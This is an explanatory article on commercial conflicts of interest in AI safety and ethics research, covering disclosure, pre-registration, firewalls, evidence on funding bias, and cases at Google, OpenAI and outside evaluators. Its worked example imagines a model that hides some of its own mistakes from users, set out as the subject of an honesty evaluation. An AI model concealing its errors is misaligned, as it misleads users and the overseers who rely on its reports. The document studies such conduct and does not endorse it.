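# Commercial conflicts of interest in AI safety and ethics research: firewalls, disclosure, pre-registration and open tests

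## What a commercial conflict of interest is, and how AI research comes to have one

Research on the safety and ethics of artificial intelligence examines what AI models can do, how they behave and whom they might harm. Some researchers work for developers, the companies that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others work at universities, nonprofit institutes or firms that sell testing services, and many of them take a developer's money or need its permission to study a model before release. The 2026 paper *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations (structured tests of a model) that developers cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Developers had run 68% of the evaluations themselves, and they funded some of the outside organisations that ran the rest.

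A developer gains when research finds its model safe, and may have to postpone a launch when it does not. Medicine has had a similar problem for decades because drug companies fund so much drug research, and medical ethics has the most carefully worked-out account of the problem.

### Primary interest, secondary interest, risk

In 1993 Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, defined a conflict of interest as "a set of conditions" under which a secondary interest tends to have an undue influence on professional judgement about a primary one (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). Later medical writers took up his definition, and a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted a close variant in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the committee's report, defines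 a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of such influence.

The primary interest is the purpose of the professional work. For a doctor that is the patient's welfare, and for someone testing an AI model it is a true account of how the model behaves. The usual secondary interest is income, which is objectionable only if a professional gives it more weight than the primary interest when making a decision.

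A conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not anyone gives way to it. A researcher who owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if she reports honestly that its model is safe. Inventing data is worse, but it isn't a conflict of interest if the researcher has no ties. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, makes the same distinction: once money has distorted a judgement, the offence is misconduct or bribery and calls for other procedures. This is also why he objects to rules against "even the appearance" of a conflict. Outsiders can rarely see motives, so every conflict is a matter of how the circumstances look to a reasonable and informed person.

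Researchers miss the point when they answer, as they often do, that they would never let money sway them. Nobody has accused them of that, and people do not always know their own motives. A better reply is that readers should judge the results and ignore the funding. Thompson responds that many people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The case for judging the results alone is stronger in AI research than in medicine when the model and the test questions are both public, because a competent outsider can rerun the test. It is weakest for an unreleased model, which hardly anyone outside the developer can examine.

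Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies' committee judged by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could follow. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the researcher's discretion, meaning how many decisions she can make without anyone checking. Seriousness depends on what is at stake, how many people the consequences reach, and how far the researcher answers to independent reviewers. AI research does worst on discretion, because AI evaluation has few standard methods. The committee noted that the more closely researchers follow such methods, the less room there is for improper influence.

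### Institutions, careers, friends and beliefs

Institutions can also have conflicts of interest. The National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, a later chapter of the same report, describes these as arising when an institution's finances, or those of its senior officials, put its main purposes at risk. Its starkest example is the gene-transfer trial at a University of Pennsylvania research institute in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999. The company that had developed the treatment contributed $25 million to the institute's annual budget. The institute's director, who led the research, had founded the company and kept a stake in it, and the university also had a financial interest.

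It is easier to take a researcher with a conflict of interest off a project than to take the whole institution off it. Two associations of American universities and medical colleges therefore recommended in 2008 a presumption against conducting research on human subjects at an institution that has a conflict of interest in that research, unless someone makes a compelling case for an exception. Applying the same presumption to AI would call into question most of the evaluations that developers cite.

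Besides money, Thompson and the committee both list professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, students and colleagues as secondary interests. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, not because it corrupts more. Non-financial ties are common in AI safety. METR, a nonprofit that tests developers' models, has disclosed that some people on one of its projects "have close personal relationships with AI company staff", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

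Belief is harder to classify as a conflict of interest, and neither medical text lists it. A researcher convinced that AI will soon cause a catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as a warning, while one who thinks such fears are silly may read it as noise. Neither gains anything by doing so. But belief can also be tied to money. Many nonprofits in the field depend on donors who give because they worry about those risks, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) describes, and an institute that kept finding AI harmless might disappoint them. This gives the institute an incentive to find danger, the opposite of a developer's incentive, and a rule against taking developers' money doesn't address it.

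### Five arrangements

Employment is the closest tie. A safety researcher at OpenAI draws a salary from the company whose models she studies, and colleagues in other roles read her papers before publication. One former employee, speaking anonymously to the publication Transformer, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked drafts for unflattering implications. But Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from the commercial side, though he doubted that this would be as easy now.

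An institute outside a company can still depend on the company's money. In 2019 the Technical University of Munich set up its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with a grant from Facebook, now Meta. Researchers in this position don't report to the developer, but they need it to renew their grant. Weaker ties to companies are common in universities. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 15 to 20% of the papers with only academic authors mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. This count is crude because it relies on a search for company names and includes many firms other than today's AI developers.

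In a third arrangement, the evaluator takes no fee but needs access. METR, for example, accepts no payment from AI companies and keeps control of its methods. But it has a secondary interest in being given access again, because it uses the companies' unreleased models and gets computing power without paying for all of it. METR itself discloses that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

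Some companies rank their own customers. Scale AI sells training data to developers and also publishes leaderboards of their models, so it may lose a sale if it ranks a customer harshly. Meta bought nearly half of the company in 2025. Accenture is in a related position. Its AI business, Faculty, is to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, which means its staff will work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR called this a "potential" conflict of interest. Under Thompson's definition, the word "potential" is unnecessary, and calling the arrangement a conflict of interest does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

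The most indirect tie is through philanthropy. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, has received grants from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the stake is at most 0.8% of the company, which could be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says that the foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving says that they did not go to his organisation. Moskovitz's statement answers the charge of a personal financial conflict but not of an institutional one, because a foundation that holds the shares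 has more to give away when Anthropic prospers. Although the sum is large, the tie is weak, because one grantee's report can hardly change the value of such a company.

### One study, from question to press release

Suppose a nonprofit institute wants to study how honest a forthcoming model is about its own mistakes. The developer offers to pay half the cost and provide the model before release.

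The institute could ask how often the model hides its errors from users, or how often it catches the users' errors. Both are respectable topics, but the first is awkward for the developer. The developer can steer research away from it without forbidding it, by funding the second, and researchers may also avoid it on their own. OpenAI's former employee described the thinking about work that might never get clearance as "Why would I pour all this time into it?" Inside a company, the choice of topic is protected by a firewall, a set of rules that keep people with a commercial stake from directing research. Outside, it is protected by a funding rule, under which an institute refuses developers' money or takes it only if they get no say over topics. Much depends on this stage because later safeguards can't recover a question that nobody asked. As Thompson observes, peer review is better at checking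 the results of a project than the direction of a whole field.

If the institute keeps the awkward question, it has to decide which tasks to set, what counts as hiding an error and how many runs are enough. The developer decides which version of the model the institute sees, and for how long. OpenAI, for example, says it has given outside testers early versions and, in some fields, versions with fewer safeguards, which show more of what a model can do. Testers can have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model, received four and cut down its assessment. Under a voluntary standard in the field, testers usually need 20 or more. Pre-registration protects the part of the design that the institute controls. The researchers publish a dated record of their hypothesis, method and analysis. It includes a falsification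 condition, under which they will give up the claim that the model reports its errors honestly if it hides more than 5% of them.

People then read the transcripts and judge whether the model concealed a mistake or failed to notice it. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that a financial interest can bias such judgements without the researcher's knowledge, and can affect even how researchers interpret objective measurements. If the institute publishes its prompts, software and scoring rules, others can score the transcripts again or repeat the test.

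Say the model makes 400 errors and hides 24 of them, or 6%. The developer's engineers suggest that in 14 of those 24 cases the model probably never detected the error. Without those cases the figure falls to 10 out of 386, or 2.6%, and the model passes. The engineers may well be right, but the pre-registration shows whether the researchers had planned to exclude such cases before they saw which way that would move the result.

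Whoever has editorial control, meaning the final say over the text and its release, can then report the 6% as "the model conceals its errors" or "the model discloses 94% of its errors". The firewall therefore matters again for a company's own team, and a written right to publish matters for an outside institute. That right also protects against the developer delaying or withholding the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Finally, the developer's own staff may write the press release around the most flattering sentence. Disclosure of who paid, who supplied the model and who read the draft lets a reader discount the claim, but it doesn't fix problems introduced earlier in the research. Hagendorff and Meding found an explicit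 conflict-of-interest statement in only three of their more than ten thousand papers.

### September 2026

Until the late summer of 2026, independent evaluation was a small field, "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In September, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers had not expected, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. On September 29, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one page long. The companies promise internal controls, an internal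 team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

The companies being evaluated choose their evaluators and negotiate terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this was inaccurate for some of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve whole reports. It was also undecided who would pay.

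Disinterested people are scarce among the critics too. In November, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors and attacked what the headline called a "giant loophole" in the accord. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and a note beneath her name disclosed this.

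## Whether funding changes findings: evidence from medicine and from AI research

Desai's business gives her a reason to find fault with the accord, but nobody can tell from one article whether it changed what she wrote. To learn whether money changes findings, researchers need many studies of similar questions with different funders, which medicine has. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of papers that sort clinical trials by funder and compare their results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that they can do this because most trial reports declare who paid and trials within one area are often similar enough to pool.

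### Drugs, devices and soft drinks

Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published Lundh and colleagues' review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review covered 75 papers, spanning more than 8,000 trials, that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturers' studies would find the same.

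The ratio for results is based on 25 of the papers, and the reviewers graded that evidence as moderate. The ratio for conclusions is based on 29, and they graded that evidence as low. Only four papers covered side effects, so the range for that ratio was wide, from 0.64 to 2.93.

Medical reviewers usually judge a trial with a checklist for risk of bias. It covers whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether patients and staff were kept from knowing who got the drug (blinding), how many people dropped out, and whether the researchers left out any outcomes they had measured. Company-sponsored studies did no worse on these points and did better on blinding, so a reader using the checklist would have missed the gap. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complained that no standard tool counted sponsorship itself as a risk of bias, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

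The bias can enter in ways the checklist doesn't cover. The reviewers' list of possible routes includes the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. For instance, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival, and even a flawlessly run trial will then favour the drug. There is some direct evidence of spin. In six papers that compared studies' conclusions with their results, the two agreed less often in company-sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83).

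A more innocent explanation is that companies mostly fund trials of products they already have good reason to believe in. Comparing finished studies by sponsor can't fully rule this out. But it would not explain why the conclusions depart from the results, and Cochrane's reviewers attribute the overall gap to bias.

The size of the effect varies considerably between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that five of 11 studies that looked for the effect in surgery found it. The effect was much larger in research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications, 35 of which were interventional studies, a category that includes human trials. None of the 16 interventional studies funded solely by industry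 had unfavourable findings, compared with seven of the other 19. These numbers are small, but the effect differs so much between fields that it would be a mistake to apply medicine's 1.27 to AI.

### How honest methods can add up to a biased field

Researchers tend to hear such figures as an accusation. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argue that a field's findings can favour its funders even when no researcher has given in to pressure or temptation. Their example is a class of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so in the late 1970s it seemed plausible that drugs that suppressed them would also prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, was wary of it. His group judged the drugs by whether patients died, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular.

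Showing that a drug suppresses an irregular heartbeat takes days or weeks, while showing that it helps patients live longer takes years and costs far more. Drug companies funded researchers who measured heartbeat suppression and didn't fund the others. When Winkle, a funded researcher, noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, until even researchers without company money were using their measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite one estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth, another funded researcher, held the same views before and after he took company money, and many industry-funded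 researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers to check whether this could happen without even unconscious corruption. The researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and giving nothing, which succeeds 50% of the time. In each round they test whichever option they think is better, share their data with colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Their methods differ, so one researcher's way of counting successes may put the drug's success rate at 42% and another's at 51%. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns a method from an existing researcher. Those who run more trials are proportionately more likely to be the teacher.

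A company then funds extra trials for anyone whose method makes the drug look better than some threshold, say 48%. The funding changes nobody's method or beliefs, but it makes newcomers more likely to learn a method that favors the drug. Suppose a newcomer joins 20 researchers who each run 75 trials a round, and four of them use such methods. The newcomer has a 20% chance of learning one (300 trials out of 1,500). If the company pays for 100 extra trials for each of the four, the chance rises to 37% (700 out of 1,900). Once eight of the 20 use these methods and receive the same funding, it is 61%.

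In the simulations, company money made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more money strengthened this effect. The funding had no such effect if all the researchers used the same method. Holman and Bruner also added a public funder that supported the most productive researchers. This made matters worse, because company money had helped make some of them productive. The public funder helped only when it ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants.

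The simulated researchers are rather naive, since they never ask why their colleagues' methods give different results. Still, AI evaluation has the wide choice of respectable methods that the simulation requires, and some are much quicker than others. Testing an AI model on a fixed set of questions before release, for example, takes far less time than tracking its effects on users over a year. The simulation shows that funders could tilt the field by favouring quicker work, but it is not evidence that they have.

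### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also influence the audience for research without influencing the scientists. In 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to counter unfavourable science with favourable science, and the research committee they set up sent a pamphlet stressing favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy. In the model, scientists test a new option that is better than the old one, and policymakers learn from some of them. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only the genuine results that, by chance, favour the old option.

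In an invented case from AI, an old safety filter stops 50% of dangerous requests. A regulator thinks a more expensive new filter is equally likely to stop 55% or 45%, and the true figure is 55%. Twenty research groups each test the new filter on ten requests, and it stops 110 of the 200. With so few requests per group, about a quarter of the groups will see it stop fewer than five by chance alone. In this example five groups do, with scores of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3.

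Each request that the new filter stops multiplies the odds that it is better by 55/45, and each one it misses divides them by the same amount. A regulator who sees all 20 results ends up 98% sure that the new filter is better. If a company that doesn't want to pay for it forwards only the five poor results, she sees 18 successes in 50 and her confidence falls to about 6%. If she also follows two of the other groups herself, which together report 11 successes in 20, she is still only about 8% sure, even though every number she has read is true.

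In Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, the scientists could reach the right answer while the policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong one. Policymakers did better if they listened to more scientists, if the options differed greatly, or if each study was large. In the filter example, a group that tried 1,000 requests would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the new filter stop fewer than half of them. Adding scientists often did harm if the policymakers kept listening to the same number, because the propagandist then had more stray results to choose from.

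The propagandist can also run its own studies and publish only the ones it likes, as a developer would if it tested many versions of a model and released only the best leaderboard scores. Small studies are again the most misleading. But running studies costs money and invites suspicion, and Weatherall and colleagues conclude that forwarding other people's results is often the better strategy. They caution that their simulation shows only that the tobacco companies' strategy could work, and that the evidence that it did work is mainly historical.

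### Counting ties in AI

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) extends the tobacco comparison to AI. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the published CVs of computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants and awards from large technology companies. Of the 149 people whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received such money at some point. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When they also counted past jobs, internships and doctoral fellowships, the number in this second group rose to 32 of 33.

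The percentages exclude 118 of the 267 researchers, whose CVs did not show whether they had taken company money. If none of them had, the 52% would fall to 29%. Researchers who have won an award are probably also more likely to list it than those without one are to say so. Among all AI faculty with known funding, 48 of 83 (58%) had received company money, the same share as among the ethics researchers, so the companies may simply have been paying for AI research in general.

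Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the tobacco analogy is imperfect. Most people think that technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarette makers, and the harm from an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from lung cancer. Litigation forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their intentions. Nothing comparable exists for the technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that those companies are deliberately trying to influence universities. They say they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues could not see how funding might sway them. The comparison may make people notice the problem, but it also encourages them to assume that the influence is deliberate, which the evidence can't establish.

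Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted ties on a much larger scale. They sorted author affiliations in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, into companies and non-profit institutions. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65% of the papers. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still over a third in 2024. It was highest at the most prestigious conferences and only 18% at workshops. Company authors working without outside collaborators wrote less than 3% of all the papers, so most papers with company ties were collaborations with universities.

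Bosten and Kleinberg define any company affiliation as a conflict of interest and take no position on whether it does harm. Their count covers the whole field, most of which has little to do with safety or ethics. It also misses researchers who receive money from a company but don't work for it.

### Which questions companies study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the topics that companies and universities study. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. They then searched titles and abstracts for words that point to risks in everyday use, such as medical settings, misinformation and persuasion. These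 topics made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

The gap looks different topic by topic. The percentages below give each topic's share of all the generative AI papers from that group.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
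| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Research on medicine and misinformation accounts for the whole difference between companies and universities. Without those topics, the companies' share is about as high as the universities', and companies publish proportionately twice as much on accuracy, which includes fabricated facts in model output. This would be expected if commercial interest shaped the agenda, since unreliable models are hard to sell. But universities, like companies, hardly study persuasion or copyright, and company money can't fully explain why universities neglect those topics.

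The companies devote a larger share of their research to safety and reliability than the universities do (16% against 12%, according to a footnote in the same paper). They concentrate on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release, and leave the study of ethics and bias largely to universities. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that stresses unlikely catastrophes. If they are right about the philosophy, some of the pattern comes from what researchers believe and would persist even if the funder changed.

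An earlier comparison by Hagendorff and Meding found an even smaller divide. They searched the machine-learning papers in their sample for words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "security", and the shares of academic and company papers that used them differed by only about three percentage points. They concluded that the supposed ethical superiority of academia "does not bear scrutiny". However, a word count doesn't distinguish between a paper that advertises a product's security and one that shows the product is insecure.

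### Whether companies get different answers

Studies of AI research give some support to the claim that funding shifts which questions researchers ask. Companies study a different mix of topics, although none of these studies can separate the effect of money from that of access, expertise or conviction. Nor do they test whether funding changes the answers researchers get. Abdalla and Abdalla, Bosten and Kleinberg, and Strauss and colleagues count ties and topics, but none of them compares what company-funded and independent researchers found when they asked the same question. The closest evidence is a report, cited by Abdalla and Abdalla, of leaked documents in which Google scientists were told to "strike a positive tone". That is evidence of pressure on the wording at one company, but it doesn't show how often the pressure worked.

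Hagendorff and Meding expect funding to affect machine learning mostly by shaping research agendas, though they think unwelcome results may also go unreported. This is a reasonable guess. The evidence from medicine is a reason to take the second claim seriously, but it doesn't show how often unwelcome results go unreported in AI.

A review like Cochrane's would be hard to do in AI. Reviewers need to know who paid for each study, but machine-learning papers have rarely declared conflicts of interest. They also need studies of the same question, but AI researchers use many different tests on models that developers soon replace. It is also harder to tell which results favour the company than it is with a drug maker, which wants its drug to work. An AI developer wants its model to look safe, but a finding that the model is dangerously capable also advertises its power. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest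 the more practical approach of comparing individual researchers' work before and after they join a company.

### The reward for criticism

*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay responding to philosophers who want journals to require disclosure of industry ties, argues that most published work on the ethics of AI is negative and that careers depend on keeping it so. It draws on the philosopher Peter Königs, who holds that journals are far more likely to publish an article that criticises AI than one that praises it. It adds that grants go to people who can describe an ethical problem in need of study, and that academics have their own grievances because AI has upset their teaching and may lower the value of their expertise. On this view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts hardly distort the literature, and they keep it from being even more one-sided.

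Professional advancement is a secondary interest in Thompson's sense, so the essay is right to call this a conflict of interest, but it claims more than its evidence supports. It lists many harms that philosophers write about but gives no figures on how journals treat papers for and against AI. A large number of critical papers could also mean that there is a lot to criticise, and the essay concedes that the right amount of criticism depends on how harmful the technology is.

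Opposing biases also may not offset each other. In one version of Weatherall and colleagues' model, a fair-minded journalist reports one result from each side in every round. The audience never learned faster than it did from results picked at random, and it often learned much more slowly. The model deals with experimental results, so it applies only loosely to philosophical arguments. But many claims about AI safety are empirical, and on those claims critics and companies are often addressing different questions. Papers on algorithmic bias, for example, don't correct a developer's mistaken claim that its model can't help anyone build a weapon.

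## Firewalls between a research team and the company that employs it

Often only a developer's staff can check a claim about its models, because nobody else has the unreleased versions, the training data or the records of how customers use them. A firewall is meant to let those people work for the company without taking instructions from anyone who profits from the result.

An employer can put pressure on its researchers at several points, and a firewall needs a rule for each.

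| What the rule covers | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Researchers choose from topics that product or policy staff have approved | The head of research makes the final choice, and the company announces when it drops a topic |
| Budget | An executive responsible for the product sets it each year | A board committee without commercial staff sets it for several years |
| Data | Researchers ask a product team for each extract | Researchers search the records themselves, and the company logs any refusal |
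| Publication | Legal, policy and communications staff can ask for any change | Reviewers may object only on listed grounds, in writing and by a deadline |
| Pay and dismissal | A manager with a commercial stake decides both | A committee without commercial staff decides both, and judges the quality of the work |

One weak rule can make a firewall fail, even if the others are strong. For example, a team with a guaranteed right to publish will have little to publish if product managers decide which records it sees. The rules on pay and dismissal matter most, because a researcher who fears for her job may choose a safer topic or softer wording without anyone asking her to.

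Even the strong form of the publication rule gives the company some control over what is published. A developer has good reason to withhold customers' private conversations or instructions for making a weapon. But a reviewer who only wanted a more positive tone would have no grounds for requiring changes.

### How Wall Street separated analysts from bankers

Companies pay investment banks to sell their shares to the public. The banks also employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy, and a favourable report can help a bank win a company's business. Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, writes in *Time to Move On* that 12 firms "published biased research to curry favor with investment banking clients" during the dot-com boom.

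The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the banks, and a federal court approved a settlement (SEC, *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2003). Roland (2025), in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, puts the settlement at $875 million. It also required the banks to keep a "communications firewall" between research and investment banking, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025). FINRA's *Research Analyst Rules* describes some conflicts of interest as "too pronounced to be cured by disclosure".

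FINRA later adopted a rule for all its member firms, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, which sets out the separation clause by clause. Bankers may have limited input into which companies analysts cover, but research managers make every final decision. A firm that stops covering a company must tell its customers and publish a last report with a final rating. If that is impracticable, it must give its reason for stopping. This makes it harder for a bank to protect a client by quietly ending coverage.

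Senior managers outside investment banking set the research budget. No banker may supervise an analyst or influence her pay, and the firm may not reward her for contributing to its banking business. A committee that reports to the board and includes no bankers reviews each lead analyst's pay at least once a year. It considers the quality of her research, her ratings from clients and from colleagues outside investment banking, and how the shares she recommended later performed. It must record its reasons.

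Bankers may not read a report before publication, though lawyers and compliance staff may. The company the report covers may check it only for factual errors. Bankers and other employees may not retaliate, or threaten to retaliate, against an analyst for an unfavourable report that could hurt the firm's business.

The rule also limits contact between the two departments. Analysts may not take part in pitches for banking work or join the tours on which a company markets its shares, and bankers may not direct them to promote a deal to customers. After a company first sells shares to the public, a bank that took part in the sale must usually wait at least ten days before publishing research on the company. If a developer adopted similar terms, its sales executives would not see a safety paper before publication, and its safety researchers would stay away from product launches.

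FINRA and the New York Stock Exchange reported in December 2005 that their firewall rules had helped to restore the integrity of research by "minimizing the influence of investment banking", according to a regulatory notice on vLex, a legal database. They drew on academic studies, press coverage and commentary, but they were judging their own rules after only a few years. Share prices had also collapsed since the boom, which would have made analysts more pessimistic even without a firewall.

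A better test is to compare how a company's own bank and other firms rate its shares at the same time. Rule 2241 gives investors some of the information they need by requiring firms to state what percentage of the companies they rate "buy", "hold" and "sell" were recent investment banking clients. If 40% of a bank's "buys" are clients but only 5% of its "sells" are, the bank may be flattering its clients, or it may be good at choosing them, just as drug companies may mainly fund trials of drugs that work.

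In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, subject to the court's approval, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Several banks had asked for this, arguing that the restrictions were no longer necessary. Cook agreed because regulators had since rewritten the rules for analysts, and SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda called the old requirements "outdated and costly". A developer that adopts a firewall voluntarily will also face continuing costs as the memory of the scandal fades, but it will not need a court's permission to relax the rules.

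AI developers would find a firewall harder to run than banks do. A bank's analysts mostly judge other companies, using information that other investors can also get, while a safety researcher judges her own employer's product using data that the employer controls. The market eventually tests an analyst's recommendations, but it may take years to learn whether a model was as safe as a researcher said.

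FINRA can also punish firms that break its rules. It fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million for disclosure and supervision failures, a case listed in Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241*. No comparable body polices the separation between an AI company's researchers and its sales staff.

### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

In June 2020, Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its existing checks of its scientists' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin revealed the policy that December. Their report, which Insurance Journal carried as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), lists topics including China, the oil industry, COVID-19, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

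The company gave its reason on a page for research staff: "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Legal and regulatory problems are normal grounds for a lawyer's review, but reputation is a much broader ground, since almost any unflattering finding about a product can harm the seller's reputation.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems, which services such as YouTube use to choose what people see. In *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, Hasnain quotes Reuters' account that the draft contained warnings about disinformation, unfair results and "political polarization". Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "strike a positive tone", an instruction Abdalla and Abdalla cite, and the published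 version was more favourable. The manager added that this didn't mean hiding "from the real challenges". Google declined to comment on the story.

A rule that let reviewers object only on listed grounds would have helped, because the manager intervened after the research was finished, too late for rules protecting the choice of topic and method to matter.

The story broke in the same month that Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* mentioned both. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its security policies by moving confidential files out of the company.

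Outsiders could not easily tell whether either departure was retaliation. A ban on retaliation does little good unless someone other than the managers involved decides whether retaliation has occurred.

### Economic research at OpenAI

In 2025, a dispute arose at OpenAI over which research the company wanted to publish. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report, based on four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm".

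OpenAI says it only widened the team's scope. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, it hired a chief economist and expanded the research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects". This view is reasonable for a company because, unlike a university, it can change the technology that causes the problem.

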